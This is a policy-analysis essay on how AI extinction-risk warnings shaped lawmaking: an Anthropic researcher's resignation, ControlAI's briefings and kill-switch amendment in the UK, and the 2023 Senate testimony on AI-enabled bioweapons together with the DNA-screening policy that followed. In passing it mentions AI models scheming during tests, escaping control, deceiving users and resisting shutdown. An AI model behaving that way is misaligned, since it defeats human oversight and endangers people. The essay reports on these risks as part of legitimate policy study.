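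The next prominent warning came from Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years as a researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic. On 8 September 2026 he announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic. He wrote that the two companies were "gambling with our lives", and that AI systems would soon be able to "hack anything" and acquire real power and resources. He also said that some people working on AI believed it could threaten human life by the end of the decade. The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026).

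Coxon's warning still gave little detail, but it included a rough pathway and an approximate date. The evidence was his word as an insider, soon backed by Evan Hubinger, a senior colleague who leads alignment science at Anthropic. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct and that the company did not yet have a plan for controlling systems smarter than the people who build them. Hubinger also put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10 per cent. This gave officials a figure for p, but it was one expert's personal estimate, and no test result could confirm it.

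The News International credited Coxon with getting three senators with very different views on AI, Ted Cruz, Amy Klobuchar and John Thune, to back the same bill, which years of hearings had failed to do. The bill would let federal regulators demand safety tests and block models that posed a catastrophic risk. According to the newspaper, Congress had ignored earlier insiders but found Coxon harder to dismiss because Hubinger confirmed within hours what Coxon had written.

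The claim is weak. The article appeared four days after the posts, which is very little time for three senators to negotiate a bill. Its own sub-heading said the resignation had "reignited" a bipartisan push, so the push must have begun earlier. The announcements about escaped models that summer had also given senators a separate reason to act. By early December, none of the main federal proposals on advanced AI matched the article's description, and none had become law. At most, this evidence shows that the resignation drew attention to a debate already under way.

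| Warning | Detail | What officials did afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | A remedy with a fixed length | Did not impose a pause |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Almost none | Quoted it in speeches and promised to study the risk |
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | A remedy with two conditions | No known ban |
| Coxon's resignation, September 2026 | A rough pathway and date, and an insider's word | Reportedly united three senators behind a bill |

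These cases are too few and too different to show what any one kind of detail contributed. Between the first and the last, AI models became far more capable and the public became much more familiar with them, so people would probably have responded differently to the same warning in 2026.

### The furthest step

The extinction statement deserves clear credit only as far as the second of the six policy steps, a public stance. Sunak quoted it word for word and von der Leyen cited its signatories, so that part of their speeches clearly came from it. Britain's AI Safety Institute is the best candidate for an effect on the fourth step, executive action. Sunak used the statement to justify acting, and it may have made the institute easier to defend. But the money, the taskforce and the meeting with the executives all came before the statement, and he probably had enough reason to set up the institute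 without it.

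## What happened when lawmakers were briefed in person on extinction risk

ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against building superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), has shown lawmakers the 2023 statement in hundreds of private meetings and added its own request. It started in Britain in late 2024 with no contacts in Parliament. Leticia García Martínez, one of its policy advisers, has since published two detailed accounts of the meetings. They give a rare view of what lawmakers hear about extinction risk in private, but she wrote them as a campaigner, and most of the figures come from ControlAI.

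### Inside a briefing

By mid-May 2025, García Martínez had briefed more than 70 members of the House of Commons, the House of Lords and the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2025), she estimates that 80 to 85 per cent of them were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from using a chatbot for simple tasks such as help with a speech. Their staff knew slightly more, though one told her that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes". Staff had little time to learn more, since an MP typically has three to five staffers, many of whom deal mainly with constituents' problems.

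A briefing lasted about 45 minutes. If the campaigner opened by saying that AI could cause extinction, the lawmaker was likely to ask how, and she, a stranger from a campaign group, would have to prove it. So she quoted the 2023 statement instead and handed over the list of signatories. Some lawmakers remarked that even Bill Gates was on it. Others suspected the executives on the list of exaggerating to attract investors. She responded by pointing to the scientists who had signed, and to employees who had risked losing millions of dollars in shares by speaking out.

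She then made a few simple points. AI is "grown, not built", in that developers train a system on data instead of writing it line by line, so they understand little of how it works. Companies are also building agents that act with little human instruction. And engineers have to show that a bridge, a drug or an aircraft is safe before the public uses it. The main research she cited was a 2024 paper on models that schemed during tests, written by Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. She could explain it with a video of less than two minutes and an article in *The Times*. She also brought opinion polls and press cuttings, which lawmakers often asked to keep. Finally, she asked for their public support.

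A briefing like this supplies a rough pathway, a little evidence and a remedy. It includes no date, and nothing an attacker could use.

### Why the briefers avoid technical detail

García Martínez left out most of the technical detail because lawmakers have to explain their position to constituents and colleagues. They may find a dense argument persuasive during the meeting but forget it soon afterwards, and they will be reluctant to speak in public about something they can't put in their own words. The Chilean officials' poor recall suggests her concern about forgetting is justified.

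A point that is easy to repeat can still prove very little. Developers also "grow" the AI systems that sort photographs, and nobody expects those to kill anyone. A lawmaker who knows only the slogan will struggle to respond when a better-informed opponent points this out.

A conversation can partly make up for this, because the briefer can find out what the lawmaker doubts. One parliamentarian thought that a company's board would stop any project that posed an unacceptable risk. More test results would not have changed that view. García Martínez recommends asking people who believe this whether boards always work perfectly, and says most quickly see that they don't. Someone writing a warning has to guess which objection the reader will raise, so a written warning may need more detail than a meeting does.

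### The lawmaker who asked what to do

In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez describes a parliamentarian who interrupted halfway through an explanation to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" The parliamentarian added that it was possible to go home fully aware of the danger and still have no idea what to do. A local politician can see what would help a poor bus service, García Martínez writes, but no single lawmaker can stop a company in California from training a model. She now raises possible next steps earlier in the meeting.

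A backbencher cannot regulate AI alone, so the useful detail was what each lawmaker could do, such as sign a statement, question a minister or speak in a debate. ControlAI's first request, to sign a statement, was easy to carry out, like sending the tax reminder letters in Hjort's study of Brazilian mayors. But signing a statement does far less to reduce the risk of extinction than a reminder letter does to collect unpaid tax.

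### How many signed

When ControlAI first showed its draft statement to staffers and MPs, they said nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". By mid-May 2025, about one in three of the lawmakers García Martínez had met had signed it. By February 2026, she had given 140 introductory briefings, 126 of them to lawmakers in person, and more than 100 lawmakers had signed.

The number of lawmakers who had signed reached 125 on 5 May 2026, after more than 160 meetings, according to an assessment co-written by lgonza, a member of Torchbearer Community, which works with ControlAI. Of the 125, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the two Houses. About 48.5 per cent of lawmakers who had not signed before their meeting later signed.

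The staffers were wrong, but that doesn't show that the word "extinction" helped. ControlAI did not offer a milder text to a comparable group of lawmakers, so nobody knows how many signatures one would have attracted. The lawmakers who accepted a meeting were also probably more open to the subject than those who ignored the invitation.

The briefings may not account for all the signatures. At a rate of 48.5 per cent, 160 meetings would produce about 78 signatures, so nearly 50 must have come some other way. lgonza attributes only five to ten to e-mails from constituents. García Martínez recalls that the first ten supporters were the hardest to find, and that after 40 or 50 had signed, supporters began introducing their colleagues.

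The success rate also rose. If a third of the first 70 lawmakers signed and 48.5 per cent of all 160 did, about 60 per cent of the later 90 signed. The two percentages may not count lawmakers in quite the same way, but the rise is large. García Martínez advises briefers to keep about 80 per cent of a pitch unchanged, so the message probably changed less than the circumstances did. Later lawmakers could see that colleagues they trusted had already signed, and she adds that deepfakes and the speed of AI development had made the subject feel more urgent.

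### What a signature is worth

A lawmaker could sign the statement without believing that extinction is likely or choosing between competing sets of rules. Its first sentence only reports that Nobel laureates, scientists and chief executives have called the risk of extinction a global priority. The next two say that specialised AI is beneficial and that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". The last calls on Britain to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI systems.

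lgonza nevertheless classes it as a demanding request, and compares the campaign with eight others. ControlAI comes out at or near the top for speed. Zero Hour, which campaigns for a climate and nature bill, took about five and a half years to win the support of 246 parliamentarians. The assessment openly declares a conflict of interest, since some of ControlAI's staff founded Torchbearer Community and ControlAI commented on the draft.

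The ranking also depends on who is counted. About 46 of ControlAI's signatories were MPs, or 7 per cent of the House of Commons. The People's Pledge, which campaigned for a referendum on membership of the European Union, signed up 87 MPs in about a year. It had a wealthy chairman, a sympathetic press and a cause that voters already knew, so ControlAI's result may still be more impressive. But the most useful comparison is with Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, which collected 412 MPs' signatures on a parliamentary motion. Parliament passed a binding climate law three and a half years after the Big Ask began, but nothing comparable has followed ControlAI's campaign yet.

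The House of Lords held two debates after the briefings. On 8 January 2026, one peer urged the government to recognise superintelligence as an extinction threat, prevent its development in Britain and seek an international ban (Parallel Parliament, 2026). On 3 February, Baroness Berger asked what assessment ministers had made. Lord Leong replied for the government that there was "considerable debate" about superintelligence and that the AI Security Institute helped the government assess serious risks (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

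Some people who share ControlAI's fears were unimpressed. One critic pointed out that the Lords debate five to ten subjects every working day, and wanted to see lawmakers who had made the danger one of their core issues. The critic also thought it an open question whether a campaign for a ban does more good than one for better testing and a stronger AI Security Institute. These objections are fair, because signing is only the second of the six policy steps and requires little of a lawmaker.

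Other groups were lobbying the same people. García Martínez cites MPs' calls for a prohibition in December 2025 debates as one sign that her message was spreading. But PauseAI UK (2026), which campaigns for a pause in advanced AI development, helped organise a debate on AI safety that month and coordinated a letter signed by more than 60 politicians. The MP who opened the debate thanked PauseAI for its help and recommended its briefing, according to Westminster Brief.

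### From a statement to a clause

One signatory, the Labour MP Alex Sobel, went much further. On 18 March 2026 he and MPs from several parties proposed an amendment to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which ControlAI had helped to draft. The amendment, New Clause 12 (NC12), would have let ministers order the shutdown of a data centre, or of an AI system running in one, during an emergency.

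To write a law, the drafters had to settle questions that the three-paragraph statement had avoided. As Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) sets out, an emergency had to meet three conditions:

- something had compromised an important computer network;
- an AI system used or deployed by a data centre had caused or contributed to it;
- the result was likely to be large-scale disruption of essential services, serious damage to national security, or severe harm to human life on a large scale.

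Data centres would have had to install the necessary equipment and hold regular drills. Ministers would have had to report to Parliament within seven days of ordering a shutdown, and operators could have challenged some emergency measures in the High Court.

The clause did not quite match the danger ControlAI warns about. Sobel told MPs that the power would cover the development of superintelligent AI in British data centres, and that ministers could use it if there was enough evidence that something would go wrong, according to Parallel Parliament's *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate* (2026). But under the text, ministers could act only after a network had been compromised. The text also defined "used or deployed" as available to a substantial number of people in Britain or to providers of essential services, which would seem to exclude a model still in a company's laboratory.

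ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* emphasizes the clause's definition of superintelligence, possibly the first in any law. But the term appears only in a list of subjects for a report that ministers would publish every six months.

MPs debated the clause on 16 June 2026. Melanie Ward, a Labour MP who supported it, spoke of losing control of superintelligence but also cited a forecast by the National Cyber Security Centre that attackers would use AI to find unknown software flaws. The minister replied that the bill already let the government give orders to regulated organisations when a threat to their networks endangered national security, and that the government could make an organisation stop using an AI model and isolate it (Hansard 2026, the official record). Sobel asked for a meeting.

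MPs voted on three other amendments that day and rejected them all, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. NC12 never came to a vote, and the bill passed the Commons without it. ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* reported that the Liberal Democrat Tim Clement-Jones proposed a similar power in the Lords.

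The minister's answer was reasonable. The existing power covers threats as well as actual breaches, so it is wider than NC12 in that respect, but it does not include the drills and equipment that would make a quick shutdown possible. Unlike the 2023 statement, NC12 was specific enough that a minister had to say which part of it the government already had, so supporters learned what they still needed to argue for.

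Most of the people ControlAI had briefed could not grant its request. lgonza found records of at least 530 meetings about AI between ministers and the industry or its supporters from late 2024 to the end of 2025, and of about one with ControlAI. Ministers had heard far more from the industry than from its critics, though they meet companies for many legitimate reasons.

### A bill to ban superintelligence

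On 8 September 2026 Sobel introduced a bill, drafted by ControlAI, to ban the development, deployment and operation of superintelligence in Britain. He used a procedure that gives a backbencher a few minutes to argue for a new law. Bills without government support usually have little chance of passing, and MPs often introduce them to raise awareness, as MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) explains.

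Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, wrote to the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, asking him to support the bill and seek an international agreement. Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that the government did not think the bill was the right approach. The bill's second reading was due on 13 November, and it does not appear to have become law.

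The letter is better evidence of commitment than the earlier statement because its signatories backed a specific, very restrictive bill. But it came three days after Coxon's resignation, so the briefings were not the only reason to sign. A month later, the government still had not decided how far its own rules should go or which risks they should cover, according to Breese (2026) in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*.

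### Canada and the United States

In Canada, one ControlAI employee met 100 lawmakers in about nine months. Andrea (2026), who works for ControlAI, credits the campaign with a series of parliamentary hearings on AI risk and superintelligence, where two ControlAI staff and several other researchers and campaigners testified. The hearings are a real sign of lawmakers' attention, but the claim that the briefings led to them is again the campaign's own.

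In the United States, the equivalent of 1.2 full-time employees briefed 18 members of Congress and staff from more than 90 congressional offices over a similar period. Most of the people briefed were therefore staffers, whereas nine in ten of García Martínez's introductory briefings were with lawmakers themselves. The American request, a worldwide ban on developing superintelligence, was also harder to grant from the start. ControlAI does not support moratoriums on data centres, because they would not remove the danger.

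García Martínez quotes another advocate, who writes as Mass_Driver and found the same lack of basic knowledge in Washington. In December 2024, at least five offices, some belonging to members of the Judiciary Committee, were surprised to hear that existing whistleblower laws did not cover AI developers. A member of the House of Representatives did not know that people cannot simply read how a language model works. A district office director asked for material explaining what a data centre was. Mass_Driver was arguing for more advocacy funding and may have picked the most striking examples, but they resemble what García Martínez saw in Britain.

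The two accounts differ in what surprised people. British parliamentarians were struck by how the danger arises, because no engineer had programmed AI systems to deceive their users or resist being shut down. In the other account, the surprise was the gap in the whistleblower laws, and a staffer can start drafting a bill to close that gap without first deciding whether extinction is likely.

On 23 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and pause the most advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Several employees of AI companies endorsed it. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) gave the bill little chance in a Republican Congress and reported no connection with ControlAI. ControlAI had been asking congressional offices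 for such a ban, but the Future of Life Institute had publicly called for one almost a year before the bill was announced.

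## The 2023 Senate testimony on AI and biological attacks, and what followed

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, signed the extinction statement in May 2023. Eight weeks later he gave the US Senate a much more specific warning, that AI might soon help people without expert training carry out biological attacks. He explained how this could happen, made a forecast and proposed remedies, but described no particular plot. The government soon adopted policies that partly matched his proposals. A new president revoked the main policy in January 2025.

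### What Amodei told the Senate

Amodei testified on 25 July 2023 before a Judiciary subcommittee chaired by Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, with Josh Hawley as its senior Republican. *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023) sorts the dangers of AI by how soon they might arrive. Amodei wrote that bias and misinformation were already present, that the misuse of AI in science, especially biology, was two to three years away, and that systems that escape human control were further off. He asked senators to concentrate on the misuse of AI in science. He thought the long-term dangers were too abstract and distant for policymakers to approach directly, and suggested treating the nearer ones as practice.

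He wrote that some steps in making a biological weapon require expertise that nobody can get from a search engine or a textbook, and that an AI system that supplied this expertise would let many more people attempt an attack. He did not name a pathogen or say which steps he meant.

His evidence was a six-month study by Anthropic and outside biosecurity experts. They found that AI systems could fill in some of the difficult steps, "but incompletely and unreliably". Amodei gave no figures in public. He said he was giving the findings "at a very coarse level of detail" and offered any senator a fuller briefing in private. He added that the officials and researchers Anthropic had already briefed all found the results disquieting.

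Amodei's forecast was an extrapolation. He wrote that an AI system's power depends roughly on the number of chips used to train it, multiplied by the speed of the chips and the efficiency of the algorithms. He estimated that the number of chips was growing two- to fivefold a year, that chip speed was doubling every one to two years, and that efficiency was doubling every year. Together, these estimates imply growth of about 6 to 20 times a year, or about 30 to 8,000 times over two to three years. Even if they were right, they could not show how powerful a model must be to guide a beginner through a difficult laboratory procedure. Senators had to rely on the unpublished study for that.

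Amodei also qualified the forecast, writing that there was a "substantial risk" that AI systems would be able to fill in all the missing pieces, but only if nobody put suitable safeguards in place.

He recommended that the government secure the AI supply chain, from chipmaking equipment to the finished models, which thieves might steal. He also wanted to require new models to pass safety tests before release, and he wanted more money for the science of testing. These rules would have applied to Anthropic too, and he acknowledged that they might slow AI development substantially. None of his recommendations dealt with laboratories or companies that sell synthetic DNA, although an attacker would need materials as well as advice.

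### How the senators responded

Biology was one of several subjects at the hearing, although Reuters' *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack* (2023) gives the impression that it dominated. Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023) shows that Blumenthal mentioned the two-year timeline in his opening remarks but first asked the witnesses about threats to the 2024 election. Hawley began with Google's stake in Anthropic. Amy Klobuchar asked about deepfakes and telephone scams, and Marsha Blackburn about privacy and Nashville's musicians. The press release that Blumenthal's office issued the next day, *Blumenthal Questions Anthropic CEO & Academic Leaders*, also begins with election security.

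Blumenthal returned to biology in the second round of questions. According to the U.S. Senate's official record, *Senate Hearing 118-108*, he told the witnesses that their warning had "really graphic content" and should push Congress to act urgently. But he changed Amodei's warning, which was about people using AI as a source of expertise, into one about a superhuman AI that could develop a pandemic virus on its own. He said the witnesses all seemed to agree that such an AI was perhaps only a couple of years away. Amodei replied that the two-to-three-year estimate was for the biological risks, and that autonomous systems would probably take longer. Bengio said they might take a few years or a couple of decades.

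A more productive exchange concerned how Anthropic had carried out its study. Blumenthal said the company had used leading biosecurity experts, while another company, as he understood it, had used graduate students. He asked whether a law should set qualifications for testers. Amodei broadly agreed, but wanted rules that could change as people learned which tests worked. Blumenthal said the example showed why vague voluntary commitments were not enough. Knowing who tested a model doesn't help an attacker, but it gave Blumenthal an idea for a clause in a bill. No senator asked in public what else the study had found, though Blumenthal had also spoken to Amodei privately.

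*Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023) includes some evidence that sceptics could check, citing a published study in which non-experts persuaded GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, to give advice about dangerous pathogens. At the hearing, Bengio urged the government to stop companies from releasing more large models for anyone to download. He also estimated that good regulation could reduce the chance of a "rogue AI" by a factor of perhaps 100, but did not explain how he calculated this.

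The third witness, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, was more concerned with how people can keep control of AI. *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell* proposes basic safety requirements and says that any system that violates them should be removed from the market. In his opening statement, he cited helping terrorists build biological weapons as an example of a violation.

Near the end, Hawley asked each witness for one or two things Congress should do immediately. Russell wanted a regulatory agency and the power to remove systems from the market, and Bengio wanted heavy investment in safety. Amodei again asked for testing and said Congress should aim to have it in place for the biological risks by 2025 or 2026.

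### The box of test tubes

By then, White House officials had received a more concrete warning. Bloomberg's *The Threat of AI-Made Bioweapons* reports that in April 2023 Rocco Casagrande, a biochemist and former United Nations weapons inspector, carried a small black box into a secure building next to the White House. His company, Gryphon Scientific, was testing Anthropic's models. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington’s Latest Security Obsession* (2024) reports that the box held a dozen test tubes with ingredients that could have caused a pandemic if assembled correctly.

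Anthropic had left Casagrande free to brief the government on his findings. He asked Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to buy the synthetic DNA. These details come from a longer extract of the Bloomberg article in Chemjobber's *Biological weapons from AI?* (2024), a chemistry blog post. The materials were not infectious, and making them so would have taken skilled laboratory work.

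The accounts differ on which chatbot suggested the ingredients. Bloomberg named Anthropic's Claude, while Dance's *New York Times* article, *A.I. Bots Told Scientists How to Make Biological Weapons*, named OpenAI's ChatGPT.

Bloomberg also says that the box alarmed White House officials and made them aware of the danger. Its summary of the story does not name an official who decided differently because of the box. Chemjobber was scornful, writing that it was easy to fool non-scientists and that Casagrande might as well have brought a raw steak, which also contains DNA.

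The blogger had a point, because buying ingredients is much easier than making a pathogen, and Esvelt was already an expert. The box therefore could not show that a chatbot would enable a beginner to do either. But officials could learn from the box the narrower point that the ingredients were not hard to buy. This weakness in how companies sold synthetic DNA would have existed even without chatbots.

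The box was therefore more informative than William Cohen's bag of sugar, which only made a danger easy to picture. It was also less likely to give an attacker ideas at the time, because Casagrande showed it at a private meeting and Bloomberg's article came out sixteen months later.

### From the warnings to an executive order

President Biden issued Executive Order 14110, on the safe development of AI, on 30 October 2023. *Breaking Down the Biden AI EO*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, says readers might be surprised to find provisions on DNA synthesis in an order about AI. The order also covered biological weapons in its sections on testing AI models, company reporting to the government, and security reviews of federal data. Developers had to report on any model they trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, or more than 10<sup>23</sup> if they trained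 it mainly on biological sequences.

The provisions on synthetic DNA led to a screening framework, which the White House published in 2024. Companies that screen orders check whether the requested DNA could be dangerous and whether the customer has a legitimate reason to want it. The government enforced the framework by telling scientists with federal funding to buy only from companies that screened, so companies without such customers had less reason to comply.

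This was only part of what Amodei had asked for. Developers had to tell the government about their safety tests, but they did not have to pass any before releasing a model. The rules on synthetic DNA matched none of his recommendations, though they fitted what Casagrande had shown officials. The officials could have thought of screening without his box of test tubes, because the government had published voluntary guidance on it for DNA companies in 2010.

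The timing also makes it unlikely that the hearing was the main cause of the order. Jason Matheny, head of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, had raised similar concerns in the Senate in March 2023. Four days before Amodei testified, seven AI companies promised the White House they would test their models for biological and other dangers. Amodei also said that Anthropic had already briefed government officials. Those private briefings probably influenced the order more than the public testimony did.

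The public warnings may have done more to make the subject respectable. CNAS's *AI and the Evolution of Biological National Security Risks* (2024) traces them from the heads of AI companies to Vice President Kamala Harris, who said that AI-enabled bioweapons "could endanger the very existence of humanity".

Two Senate proposals from 2023 did not become law. In July, before the hearing, Senators Edward Markey and Ted Budd introduced a bill that would have made health officials assess whether AI could help someone develop a biological weapon. In September, Blumenthal and Hawley published an outline for a law that would license developers of advanced AI and create an independent body to oversee them. Biden's order therefore had no new statute behind it, and the next president could cancel it without Congress.

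### How the policy lapsed

Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on his first day back in office, 20 January 2025, less than fifteen months after it was issued. In May he signed Executive Order 14292, on the safety of biological research, which called for a new version of the screening framework. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan* gives the deadline as 1 August 2025. It also points out that the earlier framework did not fully address one known way of evading the checks, which was a good reason to revise it.

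A year after the deadline, the new version had still not appeared. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump aims to rebuild defenses against bioweapons as AI fears rise*, a *Washington Post* story from August 2026, reports that the White House had cut the staff who might have written it. As many as 30 people there worked on biological security by the end of Biden's term. After Trump returned, cuts and reorganisations meant that at times nobody did so full-time. Those who filled in included a junior fellow without a security clearance, a part-timer from RAND and two CIA employees with little expertise in the field. The White House also removed the entire staff of its pandemic office.

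These accounts come mainly from anonymous former officials who may have resented the cuts. A White House official told the newspaper that the administration had been working on policy for over a year and that the Biden-era framework was inadequate, but did not address the questions about staff.

Like its predecessor, the new administration accepted that the danger was real. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 covered DNA screening and proposed that companies share information about suspicious customers. Trump told the United Nations that year that he wanted to prevent disasters involving biological weapons. News From The States describes the two administrations' strategies as similar. But the new administration discarded the previous policy before it had a replacement, and it lost many of the people who could have written one.

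Officials began to rebuild in 2026. They revived the pandemic office when Ebola spread in Africa that spring, and by August the White House was reportedly starting a new initiative with its cybersecurity office and a senior health official. OpenAI had recently given several briefings on biological risks to the White House and half a dozen agencies. According to the Inquirer, the administration became more willing to oversee AI after new models proved able to hack into computer networks. Those hacking abilities seem to have renewed its interest in biology at least as much as any warning about biology did.

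Most of the new commitments fall short of binding rules. In June 2026, technology leaders again warned Congress about AI and biological weapons (Williams, 2026, *Tech Leaders Say AI-Created Bioweapons Are Getting Too Easy To Make*). A public letter that month called for mandatory DNA screening, and the Office of Senator Ossoff (2026) cited it when writing to the White House science office. In October, Trump and the heads of several large AI companies signed a voluntary accord on superintelligence that covers biosecurity. Panjabi (2026) writes in *I served as the White House’s top biosecurity official* that the accord leaves companies largely free to decide what their safeguards should be and when a risk is serious enough to act on. He adds that a bipartisan Senate bill on screening had not moved since January.

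### The dispute over evidence

Amodei's claim was about what researchers call uplift, which is how much an AI system improves someone's ability to do harm compared with the tools already available. A model that answers alarming questions correctly provides no uplift if the same person could have found the answers in a library. Measuring uplift requires comparing two similar groups of people, only one of which has the model.

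Anthropic's study had not done this, as Casagrande, whose company carried out the work, said in a statement to a Senate forum on 6 December 2023. *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande* (2023) is much more informative than Amodei's testimony. His team wrote several dozen questions about the knowledge an attacker would lack and put each to the models at least ten times, because the answers vary. The models often made mistakes or invented things, but answered almost every question correctly at least some of the time.

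The team also tested versions that simulated models from several months or a year earlier, asking them more than a dozen questions 10,000 times. The older versions did significantly worse. This result supported Amodei's forecast better than growth in computing power did, because it measured improvement on relevant questions. Casagrande thought the same study would probably have found little risk if done a year earlier, and that a year later dangerous models might already be available.

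| Kind of detail | Amodei's testimony, July 2023 | The box, April 2023 | Casagrande's statement, December 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pathway | AI supplies missing expertise | A chatbot helps someone choose and buy ingredients | Which gaps in knowledge AI might fill, for experts and beginners |
| Evidence | One sentence on an unpublished study | The ingredients themselves | How the tests worked, and their results in general terms |
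| Timing | Two to three years | Soon | Possibly the next year |
| Remedy | Supply-chain security, testing, research | Not public | Continued testing and safeguards |

Casagrande admitted that nobody had yet run a comparison large enough to establish how much the models would help an attacker. He described a small comparison in which RAND and Gryphon had teams plan a biological attack on paper. Some teams could use a leading model and the internet, and others only the internet. Early results suggested that the teams with a model planned the practical side of an attack better but did no better on the science.

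The result RAND published in January 2024 was less alarming. EA Crux Project's *Bioweapons* reports no statistically significant difference between the plans of teams that had AI and teams that had only the internet. This was evidence against the idea that the models of 2023 were already dangerous. Amodei had not claimed they were, and had called the signs of risk "nascent".

Small experiments also miss real effects. Suppose five of six teams with a model produce a workable plan, while only three of six teams without the model do. That difference would be worrying, but chance alone would produce a difference at least as large more than half the time, so the researchers would have to report that it was not statistically significant.

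Sceptics still had good reason to complain, because Anthropic had asked for far-reaching laws based on a study that outsiders could not examine. In August 2024, CNAS called the threat of AI-powered biological catastrophes "largely speculative". That December, a review by researchers from several universities and companies concluded that current models posed no immediate risk. Some critics remain unconvinced, including the virologist Angela Rasmussen, who argues in *Labs With Containment Breaches Shouldn’t Throw Bioweapons* (2026) that people in biosecurity usually resort to imagined scenarios because they have no evidence.

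The case for DNA screening did not depend on who was right about uplift from AI. CNAS recommended stronger screening in the same report that called the AI threat speculative, because a determined attacker with a biology degree could exploit lax DNA sellers without AI. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* notes that the cost and skill needed to develop biological weapons have been falling for nearly a century. The dispute over uplift mattered much more for the tests and reports that the order required of AI developers.

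### How the forecast turned out

The two to three years in Amodei's testimony ended between July 2025 and July 2026. The leading companies changed their own assessments shortly before that period began. According to *How to solve AI biosecurity*, an essay on the history of biological weapons, OpenAI concluded in April 2025 that its models were close to its "high" level of biological risk. In May, Anthropic reported a trial in which people with access to its new model, Claude Opus 4, did 2.53 times as well as those without it on tasks related to acquiring a biological weapon. Anthropic then introduced stricter safeguards.

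The ratio is hard to interpret without the underlying scores. An increase from 2 to 5 per cent and one from 30 to 76 per cent are both about 2.53-fold, but only the second would suggest that most people could do the tasks. Making a weapon also takes more than a good plan. Anthropic presented the safeguards as a precaution because it could no longer rule out that the model was dangerous.

Anthropic has since said that evaluations in 2025 showed its older models could not yet meaningfully assist with dangerous biological research. Current models are better at complex science, and the company has tightened its safeguards again, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. In autumn 2026 the company disclosed five cases of people misusing its models for biology, and it banned their accounts. It did not know whether the most worrying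 work was meant for a weapon.

Specialised biological AI has also advanced. In August 2026 the journal *Science* published an experiment in which researchers used AI to engineer new viruses that infect bacteria. *Newly created viruses are a warning* (Guerra, 2026) argued that there was still time to build defences. The experiment does not directly test Amodei's forecast, because it was done by experts in a laboratory and he was worried about people with neither expertise nor a laboratory.

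The difficulty of laboratory work is the main reason to doubt that AI can now fill in "all the missing pieces". Panjabi, who worked on biosecurity in the White House in 2023, writes that even if a model can write a protocol, an attacker still needs someone able to carry it out, as well as DNA, equipment and somewhere to work. Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026), in *Deterrence by Resilience*, think these barriers are falling, partly because of AI and partly because DNA is getting cheaper and laboratories are automating more of their work.

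The physician Ashish Jha accepts that many barriers remain, but in Axios' *A convergence of biological risks* (2026) he asks how likely it is that nobody will succeed in the next five years, given how many people are working on these things. If 100 groups each had an independent 1 per cent chance of success, there would be a 63 per cent chance that at least one would succeed. Nobody knows how many groups would try or what their chances are, but Jha is right that a barrier that stops almost everyone may not be enough.

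The forecast has held up well on timing and direction. In 2023 the evidence for uplift was weak, and two years later the companies with the most information were adding safeguards because they could no longer dismiss the risk. No one has shown that AI can enable an untrained person to carry out a large-scale attack, but Amodei had forecast only a risk of this, and only if nobody added safeguards. Anthropic and OpenAI did add them, so their public models are not evidence of what would have happened otherwise.

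Models that anyone can download might provide a fairer test. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the leading Chinese downloadable models lacked comparable protections. OpenAI competes with the companies that make them, but Amodei and Bengio had both warned the Senate about downloadable models in 2023, when few were capable enough to matter.

### Would more public detail have made the policy last?

The warnings of 2023 contributed to an executive order, the fourth of the six policy steps, and to a screening framework that used research funding to change DNA companies' practices. The testimony was only partly responsible for these results. The order lasted less than fifteen months, and the government missed Amodei's target of having binding tests in place by 2025 or 2026.

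Amodei could have said more in public without helping an attacker. Casagrande did so less than five months later, when he explained how many questions his team had asked, how often it repeated them and how older models compared. If Amodei had given similar figures in July, senators and scientists could have debated the strength of the evidence. The figures would also have shown its main weakness, which was that nobody had compared the results with those of people who had no AI.

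More detail would probably not have saved the order, however. Trump revoked it as part of a general change in AI policy, and his administration then endorsed DNA screening anyway. Officials needed time, staff and political support more than another test result. By 2026 the public evidence was far stronger than anything Amodei could have presented in 2023, yet the Senate's screening bill had stalled and the new framework was overdue.

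The secrecy may have caused a different problem, because Anthropic gave its most persuasive evidence to officials in private and many of the White House's biosecurity staff later left. Their successors could read the public hearing record but could not look up what those officials had heard in private. Making more of the evidence public could not have replaced thirty experts, but the people who rebuilt the policy in 2026 would have had less to relearn, which might have saved some time.

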